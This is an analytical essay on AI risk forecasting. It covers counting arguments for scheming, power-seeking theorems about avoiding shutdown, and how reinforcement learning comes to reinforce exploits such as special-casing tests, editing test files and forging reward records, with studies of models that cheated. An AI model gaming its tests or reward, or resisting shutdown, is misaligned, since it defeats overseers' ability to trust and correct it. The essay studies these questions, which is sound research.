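Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, test the counting argument on a question that researchers have already answered. A neural network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network that succeeds on new examples has to compute something fairly specific, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. There are more ways to overfit, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce an overfitting network.

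One example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions from problems to answers is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. Keeping only the functions that get all 992 right shortens that number by 4,267 digits. A function picked at random from those that remain would solve about 5,000 of the roughly 100 million other problems, yet the trained network generalised to problems it had not seen.

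The count also implies that larger networks should do worse on new data, because they can represent more functions and most of those functions are bad. But Belrose and Pope report that, with suitable training settings, wider networks usually do better on new data than narrow ones, and never do worse.

An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, which Belrose and Pope describe, shows that networks can represent the bad functions, so we can't exclude those functions from the count as impossible. The researchers trained networks to fit their training data while also rewarding them for failing on other data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%. The bad networks usually had parameters close to those of the good ones, so ordinary training passes near many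 bad networks without ending up at one.

These results are strong evidence against predicting the outcome of training from the number of functions. They are much weaker evidence that training avoids schemers, because a schemer also does well on problems it has not seen. Carlsmith made this point in his reply to the essay, arguing that if training tends to produce networks of some type, somebody has to say what that type is and show that it does not include schemers.

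### Indifference and Bertrand's chord

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They point out that the principle works for dice because people design dice to land on each face equally often. In other cases, the probabilities it gives depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, and Fox and Clemen explain partition dependence this way.

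The same problem can arise without a careless list, as in a puzzle by the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle of radius 1, so each side has length √3. A chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. The puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle. A chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), so it is longer than √3 exactly when d is less than 1/2. The probability that d is less than 1/2 depends on what "at random" means.

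| What is random | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both endpoints, anywhere on the circle | The second endpoint falls on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| The chord's distance from the centre, between 0 and 1 | The distance is less than 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, anywhere inside the circle | The midpoint falls in an inner circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

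Each method treats different things as equally likely, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer one method over another. Someone who knew how the chord was chosen could pick the right method. For example, if a person spun a pointer twice to pick the endpoints, the answer would be 1/3.

A similar gap separates the number of possible goals from the chance that an agent has one of them. Let N₁ be the number of schemer-like goals that fit the training results, and N₂ the number of other goals that do. Let w₁ and w₂ be the average chance that training produces any single goal of each kind. Then

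odds of a schemer = (N₁ × w₁) / (N₂ × w₂)

Counting goals gives only N₁ and N₂. Splitting every schemer-like goal in two, for instance by distinguishing red paperclips from blue ones, would double N₁ but halve w₁, so the odds would stay the same. The counts are uninformative without some idea of w₁ and w₂, which requires some knowledge of training.

The philosopher Michael Huemer would keep the principle of indifference but apply it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, this might permit counting goals but not functions, in which case the parallel with overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope answer that talk of goals is just a way of summarising patterns of behaviour. They also doubt that training would produce a general planner with a separate slot for its goal, since specialising is usually more efficient. Carlsmith objects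 that goals do explain behaviour, as when people buy tickets to New York because they want to go there. But he sees little reason to accept Huemer's rule, so his own argument does not depend on this objection.

### What a forecaster should have expected

Carlsmith's main reply is about what it was reasonable to believe before seeing the evidence. He gives Bob's town 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should probably think he ate Chinese food. Suppose that a week earlier Bob played golf in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. A forecaster who relied on the count would have guessed wrong, but this hardly seems a reason to stop expecting Chinese food. Carlsmith thinks overfitting is similar. Someone who knew nothing about training would have been right to take the possibility of overfitting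 seriously, and its absence does not make scheming improbable.

The reply works for a forecaster who knows nothing. But researchers have since trained and studied many networks, and Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh a count of possible goals.

He also asks how the critics would handle a murder in a town of 1,000 people, where most of us would give each resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the killer. One answer is that a murder case, unlike a set of possible goals, has an obvious unit to count. If one person held the knife, it makes sense to count people, and describing Mortimer Snodgrass in two ways doesn't make him twice as likely to be guilty.

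### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments, agreed that nobody should count functions. He said people should instead count the algorithms that compute them, because many different algorithms can compute the same function.

Suppose, for example, that every program is 20,000 bits long and can ignore any bits it doesn't need. If a program for adding needs 300 bits, the other 19,700 can be anything, so there are at least 2¹⁹⁷⁰⁰ programs that add. A program that stores the answers to the 992 training problems needs about 14,200 bits for the answers alone. That leaves about 5,800 bits to determine what it does with the other problems, so there are at most about 2⁵⁸⁰⁰ such programs. Programs that add now outnumber programs that store the answers by a factor of about 2¹³⁹⁰⁰ or more. This count correctly predicts that the network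 will generalise, so the overfitting example does not refute it.

A count of programs favours schemers only if scheming takes fewer bits than the alternatives. It might, because a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. Carlsmith doubts that a simpler goal saves much capacity. By his rough calculation, a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a very large model's capacity, and a capable model needs the concept anyway. A schemer's extra reasoning might use a thousandth of the model's processing steps, which seems a larger disadvantage. He admits that this is only a toy calculation.

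Real training adjusts parameters gradually rather than drawing programs at random. Hubinger acknowledged that his assumptions might be wrong and that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely. Turner (2024) writes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that a sound count would have to compare how much of the space of possible parameter settings leads to scheming with how much does not, accounting for the many settings that compute the same function. Turner thinks anyone who could do this could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of deep learning.

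### Whether every reasonable measure agrees

A defender of counting can accept all of this and still argue that the choice of measure, the rule for weighting the possibilities, hardly matters. In an online exchange in May 2026, one participant argued that almost any measure gives very little weight to human-friendly goals unless somebody deliberately builds specific information about them into it. Bertrand's puzzle is consistent with this, because his three methods give different probabilities for a long chord but all give a probability of zero to a chord through the exact centre.

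The other participant replied that this just counts measures instead of goals, so the same objection applies. In a supporting comparison with biology, presumably very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. Training, like evolution, adds a lot of specific information. By the end, both participants accepted that a count could provide some evidence, and the defender agreed that most of the work is finding out how training changes the odds.

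A video-game experiment, raised in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, shows how large that change can be. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. When they moved the coin to random positions in a few per cent of the training episodes, the agent learned to seek it. Countless strange goals would still have fitted the new episodes, so a forecaster who only counted goals would have made almost the same prediction in both cases and missed the effect of the small change in the data.

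Even so, "no evidence" is too strong. Suppose a forecaster has settled on a list of goals but doesn't know how strongly training favours each non-schemer goal over each schemer-like one. The forecaster thinks the factor is equally likely to be 1, 2⁵⁰, 2¹⁵⁰ or 2²⁰⁰. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, schemers are nearly certain in the first two cases and nearly impossible in the last two, so the overall chance is about 50%. If there are only 2¹⁰, schemers are likely only in the first case, and the chance is about 25%. The count therefore matters, although multiplying the ratio of goals by 2⁹⁰ only doubles the probability, and the result depends on four invented factors. One of the essay's authors later explained that "no evidence" meant a negligible amount. Showing that the amount is negligible would require knowing roughly how strongly training favours some goals over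 others.

### Theorems about seeking power

The counting is rigorous in one case. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about which actions are best for most reward functions. The theorems apply to Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. An optimal policy gets the most total reward possible, usually with later rewards counting for less.

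A hypothetical agent can either shut down or walk to one of two rooms, and it stays forever wherever it ends up. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways, and shutting down has the highest reward in two of them. With 1,000 rooms and 1,001 different rewards, shutting down would have the highest reward in only 1 of every 1,001 assignments.

The theorems extend this reasoning to more complicated environments. Take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Suppose one action leads to options that include a copy of everything the agent could do after a second action, and perhaps more. Under some further conditions, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the reassignments as the second. Turner and colleagues also define the power an agent has in state s:

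POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

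Avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions in many environments, because a shut-down agent has no other options. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck on the final screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They note that some reassignments of reward may be more likely than others in practice, and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, although they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

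In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what it shows about AI. Thorstad points out that an agent acts on the reward function it has, and has no reason to care what would be best if the rewards were reassigned. The count matters only if designers could easily have produced one of the reassigned functions by mistake. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most reassignments of moral value to these acts, helping her is not the best option, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to attack her. The example assumes a decent person, however, and it is uncertain whether training produces a decent agent.

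His most effective objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. In the example with two rooms, a Dreamland of 1,000 states would contain the best final state in 1,000 of every 1,002 assignments. If real agents would be drawn to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. It seems more plausible that agents would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. This resembles the problem with the red and blue paperclips.

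In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an agent might find power useful but be unwilling to disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad adds that language models understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it said it would not and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of what it would do. Zhong and colleagues caught models editing tests, even though those models presumably understood their instructions.

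Turner now criticizes his own work more harshly than Thorstad does. In 2024 he called this paper and a follow-up "irrelevant counting arguments". The theorems are still correct, and they help explain why staying switched on would be useful to an agent with almost any unfinished task. But to predict that an agent will resist being switched off, a forecaster needs evidence that training has given it a goal of that kind and that it would pursue the goal at other people's expense.

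### Counting in favour of good behaviour

Ignorance doesn't justify predicting that agents will behave well either. Three forecasters with the same information about the coding agent can reach different predictions by counting different things. The first lists honest work and four exploits, treats all five as equally likely, and gets an 80% chance of cheating. The second lists only "honest" and "dishonest" and gets 50%. The third counts programs, finds a million correct solutions for every program that special-cases the tests, and concludes that the agent will almost never cheat.

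Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument cannot justify such a low figure, because it only removes any support that argument gave for expecting scheming. They also offer some direct reasons. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little in response to small changes in input, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it detects a subtle cue that it can escape. This is the right kind of evidence, but they present it in a few lines and say that a fuller treatment will follow.

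Turner is more cautious. He says he is not arguing that alignment is easy, and he excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. That exclusion is now large, since developers train their leading models to work as agents.

The same limits apply to predictions about a single exploit. If the coding agent has 50 tests, there are more than a quadrillion sets of expected answers it could change, but only one way to delete the whole file. That doesn't make it a quadrillion times as likely to change answers as to delete the file. It would be more useful to know what the base policy tends to do when a test fails, and which of those responses earn reward.

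## What must hold before training fixes a particular exploit

Knowing the base policy's habits and what they earn takes a forecaster about halfway to a specific prediction. For training to turn one exploit into a lasting part of an agent's behaviour, four conditions have to hold:

- The agent tries the exploit during training.
- The exploit earns more reward than the agent's other responses to the same tasks.
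- Training reinforces it often enough before a rival behaviour takes over.
- The agent goes on using it in new situations.

People who expect an agent to tamper with its reward usually argue only that tampering would pay, which is one condition of the four.

### The base policy and the reward

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty from the reward if the policy moves away from the base policy. The best possible policy under this arrangement is

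π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a complete response, such as everything the coding agent does in one attempt at a task, and r(y) is its reward. π₀(y) is the probability that the base policy gives this response, and π*(y) is its probability under the best policy. β sets the size of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the agent closer to the base policy. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. ∝ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities we divide each product by Z, the sum of the products for all possible responses.

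The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the base policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. The average reward minus the penalty equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. Z does not depend on the policy, and KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the agent does best by matching π*.

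Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Developers can measure this prior, unlike the starting probabilities in a counting argument, by running the base policy and seeing what it does.

Suppose the coding agent gets a reward of 1 if it appears to pass every test and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. The base rates below are invented.

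| Response | Reward | Base policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program that passes | 1 | 25% | 96% |
| Special-casing the visible tests | 1 | 1% (10⁻²) | 3.8% |
| Altering the test file | 1 | 0.01% (10⁻⁴) | 0.038% |
| Forging the reward record | 1 | 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) | 0.00038% |
| Anything that fails | 0 | 74% | 0.013% |

Training makes every response that earns the reward about 3.8 times as likely, so both before and after training, special-casing is 100 times as common as altering the test file. All three exploits earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor one over another.

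Forging would have to earn β × ln(10⁻²/10⁻⁶), or about 9.2β, more reward than special-casing to become as common. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.92, nearly the full reward for passing every test. With β at 0.01, it is 0.092, so the base policy matters much less when the penalty is small.

The formula describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may not find. In 100,000 independent episodes at the base rates, the agent would special-case the tests about 1,000 times and alter the test file about 10 times. The chance that it would forge the record at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 10%, so about nine runs in ten would contain no forgery to reinforce.

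Many training runs also use little or no KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie, any split between them is equally good, so we can no longer predict from the optimum which exploit will be common. That depends on what happens during training.

### Whether the agent ever tries the exploit

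Some exploits are so rare in a base policy that training has almost no instances to reinforce. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems and used a second model to judge its answers. Some such judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the small model used any of the 14 kinds of trick the researchers were looking for. In three runs against the most easily fooled judge, the model did not adopt any of these tricks within 300 training steps.

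*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an environment much like the running example, in which the model gets an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the tests in another, and can edit both. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then took models that had stayed honest and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, which happened to cheat in about 1.2% of them. During reinforcement learning, two of the fine-tuned models went on to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, though at least one other stayed honest. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning one of the two, its cheating stayed near zero throughout. The weakness and the reward were the same each time, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned beforehand.

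These results fit the view that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model can already do. One reason for this view, which Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, is that a base model given enough attempts at a problem tends to catch up with the version trained by reinforcement learning. In their own experiment, training raised a model's success rate on 120 competition problems from 10% to 19%. They then had the base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice of word, or part of a word, wherever the two models' first choices differed. Substitutions at only about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

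A few different choices can still lead a model to a new result, because everything it writes afterwards builds on them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can combine skills the base model already has into chains of reasoning it lacked.

An exploit with several steps could arise in the same way. To forge the reward record, for example, an agent might have to find the log, work out its format and overwrite an entry. If the base policy takes each step 1% of the time once it has taken the one before, it forges the record about once in a million attempts. Suppose training on ordinary debugging tasks then rewards the agent for finding and reading logs, which raises the first two probabilities to 30% each. The agent now forges the record with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.01, or about once in 1,100 attempts, although no forgery has ever earned a reward. A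 forecaster should therefore estimate how often the agent takes each step, as well as how often it completes the exploit.

Agents with a memory can also explore without any training. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. They often took several games to discover that they could cheat, but once they had done it, they almost always did it again.

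An agent that reasons about its grader may not have to find an exploit by chance. The base rate of 10⁻⁶ already includes any such reasoning by the base policy, but training can make that reasoning more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that a late checkpoint from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 models was more reward-seeking than an early one. A comment on *Physics of RL*, the toy model from March 2026, suggests that explicit reasoning about reward could lead an AI to effective strategies even if the reasoning helps little at first.

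Suppose one episode in 100 comes to include this reasoning, and one in 1,000 of those ends in a forged record. The rate is then 10⁻⁵, and the chance of at least one forgery in 100,000 episodes rises from about 10% to 63%. An estimate made before training can therefore go out of date, so developers who rely on one should repeat the measurement during training.

### Whether it pays better than the alternatives

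How strongly training reinforces an exploit depends on how well the agent's other attempts at the same task score. Lyu and colleagues used a method that scores eight attempts at a problem together, then calculates Ψ for each by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If an exploit is the only attempt that passes, its Ψ is about 2.5. If seven attempts pass, including the exploit, its Ψ is about 0.35, so it gets about one-seventh as much reinforcement.

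Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty with 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problems, which were hard for the model in one run and easy in the other. In seven pairs, the model learned an exploit on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

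Training may not reinforce an exploit that works fairly often if the model's ordinary responses succeed almost as often. In one run, Lyu and colleagues predicted that the model would start using a fake system notice with an instruction for the judge to approve the answer. The judge accepted this notice on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the model's responses at the start of training, so the notice had little advantage and the model never adopted it.

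Special-casing earns the coding agent no extra reward on problems it can reliably solve. It does earn extra reward on problems that are too hard or have faulty tests, so the forecaster needs to know how many of these the training set contains. Altering the test file earns reward only if the grader runs the altered copy. Developers can check this before training begins, along with whether training reads the reward record.

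### Which behaviour training reinforces first

Several exploits may be within reach and pay equally well. Lyu and colleagues proposed that the first to catch on is the one that collects rewards fastest at the start. They call this rate its exposure:

exposure = N × p × a

A trick's exposure is N × p × a, where N is the number of responses in each training step, p is the share of responses that use the trick, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4% of responses and works 20% of the time has an exposure of about 2.0. One that appears in 1% and works 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3, so it should become common first even though it initially appears a quarter as often.

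The natural rates were too low to test this, so the researchers planted the tricks in the model's fine-tuning data at different frequencies. In their main experiment, the model took up a trick in 12 runs, and the trick with the highest exposure came first in all of them. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the one the model produced most often in only two. In six later runs, they planted just two tricks, one more common and the other more effective, and all six predictions they recorded before training were correct.

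This is the most direct evidence so far that someone can predict a specific exploit in advance. But it comes from one small model, short training runs and tricks the researchers already knew about. The researchers also planted those tricks, so the model didn't have to discover them. Each trick that became common in the main experiment had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. If anything like that holds for the coding agent, altering the test file ten times in 100,000 episodes would be far too few for that exploit to become common, while 1,000 instances of special-casing might be enough.

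*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to a wider range of behaviours, using an equation from population genetics. In each batch of training, the logarithm of a behaviour's weight grows by a constant times π × Ā, where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and Ā is their average advantage over other attempts. If special-casing appears in 1% of attempts and altering the test file in 0.01%, and both have the same average advantage, the logarithm for special-casing initially grows a hundred times as fast. The developers set the constant from a single run and compared the equation's predictions with the results of 318 runs.

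Without a penalty, an early lead should therefore grow. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the AI safety research group Geodesic, proves this for a simple policy that chooses between a few actions. If two actions tie for the highest reward, the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing in favour of the one that started out more likely. The 100 to 1 ratio between special-casing and altering the test file would still be 100 to 1 at the optimum with the penalty, but would widen throughout training without it.

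In the same model, Geodesic gives honest work an average reward of 0.8, because the agent can solve only 80% of its tasks, and gives a hack that always works a reward of 1. If the hack starts out rare enough, the agent learns to do honest work first, then switches to the hack with enough further training. In simulations with small batches, chance in the first few samples could also decide which of the two it learned. Geodesic describes these as illustrations, and they don't show how long the switch would take in a language model.

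Lyu and colleagues saw similar switches. In four of the runs with two planted tricks, the more common trick became dominant first, although the judge accepted the other more often. By the end of training, the other trick had replaced it in three of the four. In the fourth, the model had stopped producing the other trick, so training could not reinforce it. A forecaster should therefore say whether a prediction is about the first exploit to become dominant or the one that remains at the end of training.

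Predicting when an exploit will take over is harder than predicting which one will. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that a model that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each, the learning rate and chance. This is consistent with the results on exposure, because those compare exploits within one run, while *SimHack* compares different ways of training.

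They also built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how each batch of attempts changes later behaviour. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they predicted when cheating would take over in a larger model under eight training plans not used in the fitting. The typical error was 11%, about half that of a forecast made by running each plan five times. The simulator gives a range of times, which suits a process that depends so much on chance.

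### Whether the exploit carries over

An exploit that training has reinforced may no longer be possible when the task changes. An agent can't special-case visible tests if the new task has none, and a command that edits one log file does nothing on a system that keeps its log elsewhere.

Khalifa and colleagues trained models to cheat on arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, one model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and another's from 4% to 41%. But the form of the cheating changed. The first model had almost always cheated on the puzzles by rewriting the checking function to approve everything, while on HumanEval the models copied expected answers from the visible tests into their programs.

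The researchers conclude that the models learned a general disposition to exploit the score rather than a particular technique. That is plausible, but the models already copied some answers before training, so training may have strengthened an existing habit. The labels also came from a language model, whose agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial. Even so, the result is much better evidence that a model will cheat on new tasks than that it will use the same exploit.

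Different models can also learn different exploits in the same environment. The model that rewrote the checking function had first seen examples of cheating. A smaller model that learned to cheat without examples left the tests unchanged and replaced the puzzle's target number with one it could reach. The examples may have taught the first model its method, although the two models also differed in size.

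### When predictions make an exploit more likely

Some of the text that language models learn from is about how AI systems might cheat. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether such text can change a model's behaviour without showing it any examples of cheating. They generated one set of documents about a fictional world where Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its reward, and another about a world where it never does. They then continued training several models on one set or the other.

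In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses on a set of office-style tasks, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. Not every model responded this way, and one showed no increase. The researchers also gave a smaller model programming problems with grading code it could override. After light further training, it tried to override the tests in 0.02% of cases without documents, 0.09% after the documents about cheating, and 0.01% after the documents about honesty.

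A rise from 0.02% to 0.09% is a 4.5-fold increase, which has the same effect in the formula as an extra reward of about 1.5β. If text about forged reward records raised the coding agent's base rate by the same factor, from 10⁻⁶ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one forgery in 100,000 episodes would rise from about 10% to 36%.

Hu and colleagues call their work preliminary. Their training set about cheating contained about 150 million tokens, far more text on the subject than a model would normally see. After realistic training in how to be a helpful assistant, the models' attempts to override the tests fell to about zero, though milder effects sometimes remained. In another experiment, models trained on text about cheating showed much more reward-seeking after reinforcement learning that encouraged hacking, even though earlier training had seemed to remove the tendency.

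Later experimenters have used this method to make exploits easier for models to find. According to *Research note on negated reward hacking*, Anthropic in 2025 and the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 both told models about the available hacks, through instructions or documents, before training them in environments where the hacks would work. Results from such experiments are weak evidence of how often a model would have found the same hacks without help.

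*Consider keeping your threat models private* concludes from Hu's experiment that publishing descriptions of how AI might go wrong could make those outcomes more likely. The concern is reasonable, but developers cannot fix weaknesses that nobody tells them about. They could instead filter these descriptions out of the training data, or add text about well-behaved models. Adding text needs some care, since the documents about an honest Claude also slightly increased reasoning about reward, apparently because some of them explained that following the user's intent was the best way to get reward.

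A prediction that comes true because models read it may not have been justified when it was made. If a forecaster predicts without evidence that models will forge records, and models forge records after reading the prediction, the forecaster has changed the base rate rather than estimated it, and later forecasters should use the new rate.

### Estimating very small rates

If the base policy forges its record once in a million episodes, running it 1,000 times will almost certainly show nothing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate rare behaviour from small samples by using the fact that some prompts are far more likely to produce it than others. For each prompt they measure p, the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour. They convert p into a score,

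ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line shows how the score of the riskiest prompt rises with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and they extend it to numbers they have not tested.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 coding tasks has a p of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of tasks shrinks the exponent by a third, so after falling from 6 to 4 it should be about 2.7 for 10,000 tasks and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 tasks would then have a p of about 1.7%, which is high enough to observe by running that task a few hundred times.

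A few risky tasks can account for much of the danger. If ten of the 100,000 tasks have a p of 1% and the rest stay at 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one forgery rises from about 10% to about 18%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about seeking power. In the misuse tests, they used 900 prompts to predict the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. To measure very small values of p with little computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one exact output from the model's word probabilities. A forecaster could calculate the probability that the coding agent writes a particular command that overwrites the log, but the result would leave out every other way of forging the record.

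The method also assumes that the larger set of prompts resembles the smaller one and that the model stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so the method can estimate the base rate but not how training will change that rate.

### A forecast for the coding agent

A forecaster can estimate each exploit's probability by working through the four conditions. As before, "uses" means that the trained agent resorts to the exploit in at least 1% of new tasks. The forecaster expects about 100,000 training episodes with no penalty. All the numbers are invented. Each percentage assumes that the conditions to its left hold, which avoids the mistake in Silver's forecast about Trump.

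| Exploit | Tried | Pays | Reinforced in time | Carries over | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the visible tests | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 38% |
| Confident comments | 100% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 19% |
| Altering the test file | 100% | 60% | 20% | 70% | 8% |
| Forging the reward record | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Something not on the list | | | | | 20% |

The agent will almost certainly alter the test file at some point in training, but probably too rarely for this to become a habit before special-casing does. The forecaster gives a 20% chance that the agent tries to forge its reward, double the base rate, because the agent may reason about the grader. Forging raises the reward only if training reads it from a file that the agent can edit, which the forecaster thinks is unlikely. If it does, a forged reward could be very large, so forging might become a habit after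 fewer repetitions.

The figure for the catch-all comes from past experience. In this example, it is 20%, because reviewers of 20 similar training runs found an unlisted exploit in four of them.

If the five rows were independent, the agent would have a 63% chance of using at least one exploit. The forecaster raises this to 65% because an agent that has settled on one exploit is less likely to use another, so the chances overlap less.

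The forecaster considers special-casing the most likely exploit but still thinks it probably won't happen. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly recommends that predictions about motives reflect the whole posterior instead of whichever option gained most from the evidence. A developer using this forecast to plan monitoring would cover all five rows.

To check the forecast, someone other than the forecaster should read a sample of the agent's work on new tasks and record which exploits it used, including any that were not on the list. The forecast's accuracy can then be measured with the Brier score, which is the average over the rows of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the agent used the exploit and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities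 they believe. Someone who believes an exploit has a 15% chance expects a score of 0.1275 for saying 15%, 0.15 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

Suppose a second forecaster gives 80% to altering the test file and 5% to every other row. If the agent only special-cases the tests, the first forecaster scores 0.09 and the second 0.31. If it only alters the test file, the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.01. One result therefore cannot show who has the better method. Over many training runs that each ended in one of these two ways, the second forecaster would have the better average score only if the agent altered the test file in more than about 52% of them.

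The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If the agent did forge its reward record, a forecaster who had said 0.6% would score 0.988 on that row, and one who had said 0.01% would score 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened) would be much further apart, at 5.1 and 9.2. The logarithmic score is better for rare exploits that would do a lot of harm, although a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score.

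## What agents have exploited, and how well it was predicted

People can score forecasts this way only if they wrote them down before training, which they have seldom done. Most of what researchers know about exploits comes from stories they told afterwards. A few experiments do let us compare what people expected with what an agent did. For each, we can ask whether people expected the agent to exploit some weakness, whether they expected the particular exploit it used, and whether the agent was looking for weaknesses at all.

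### Catalogues of surprising exploits

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers who breed computer programs by copying them with small changes and keeping the best. Lehman and colleagues requested the stories through the field's mailing lists. In some of the stories, evolution found bugs that the programmers hadn't known about.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes similar exploits by trained agents. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game kept circling to collect power-ups and never finished the race. In another, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball, so the person judging it thought it had grabbed the ball. Anyone might have guessed that the claw would find some way to fool its judge, but guessing that it would hover would have required thinking about what the judge could and couldn't see.

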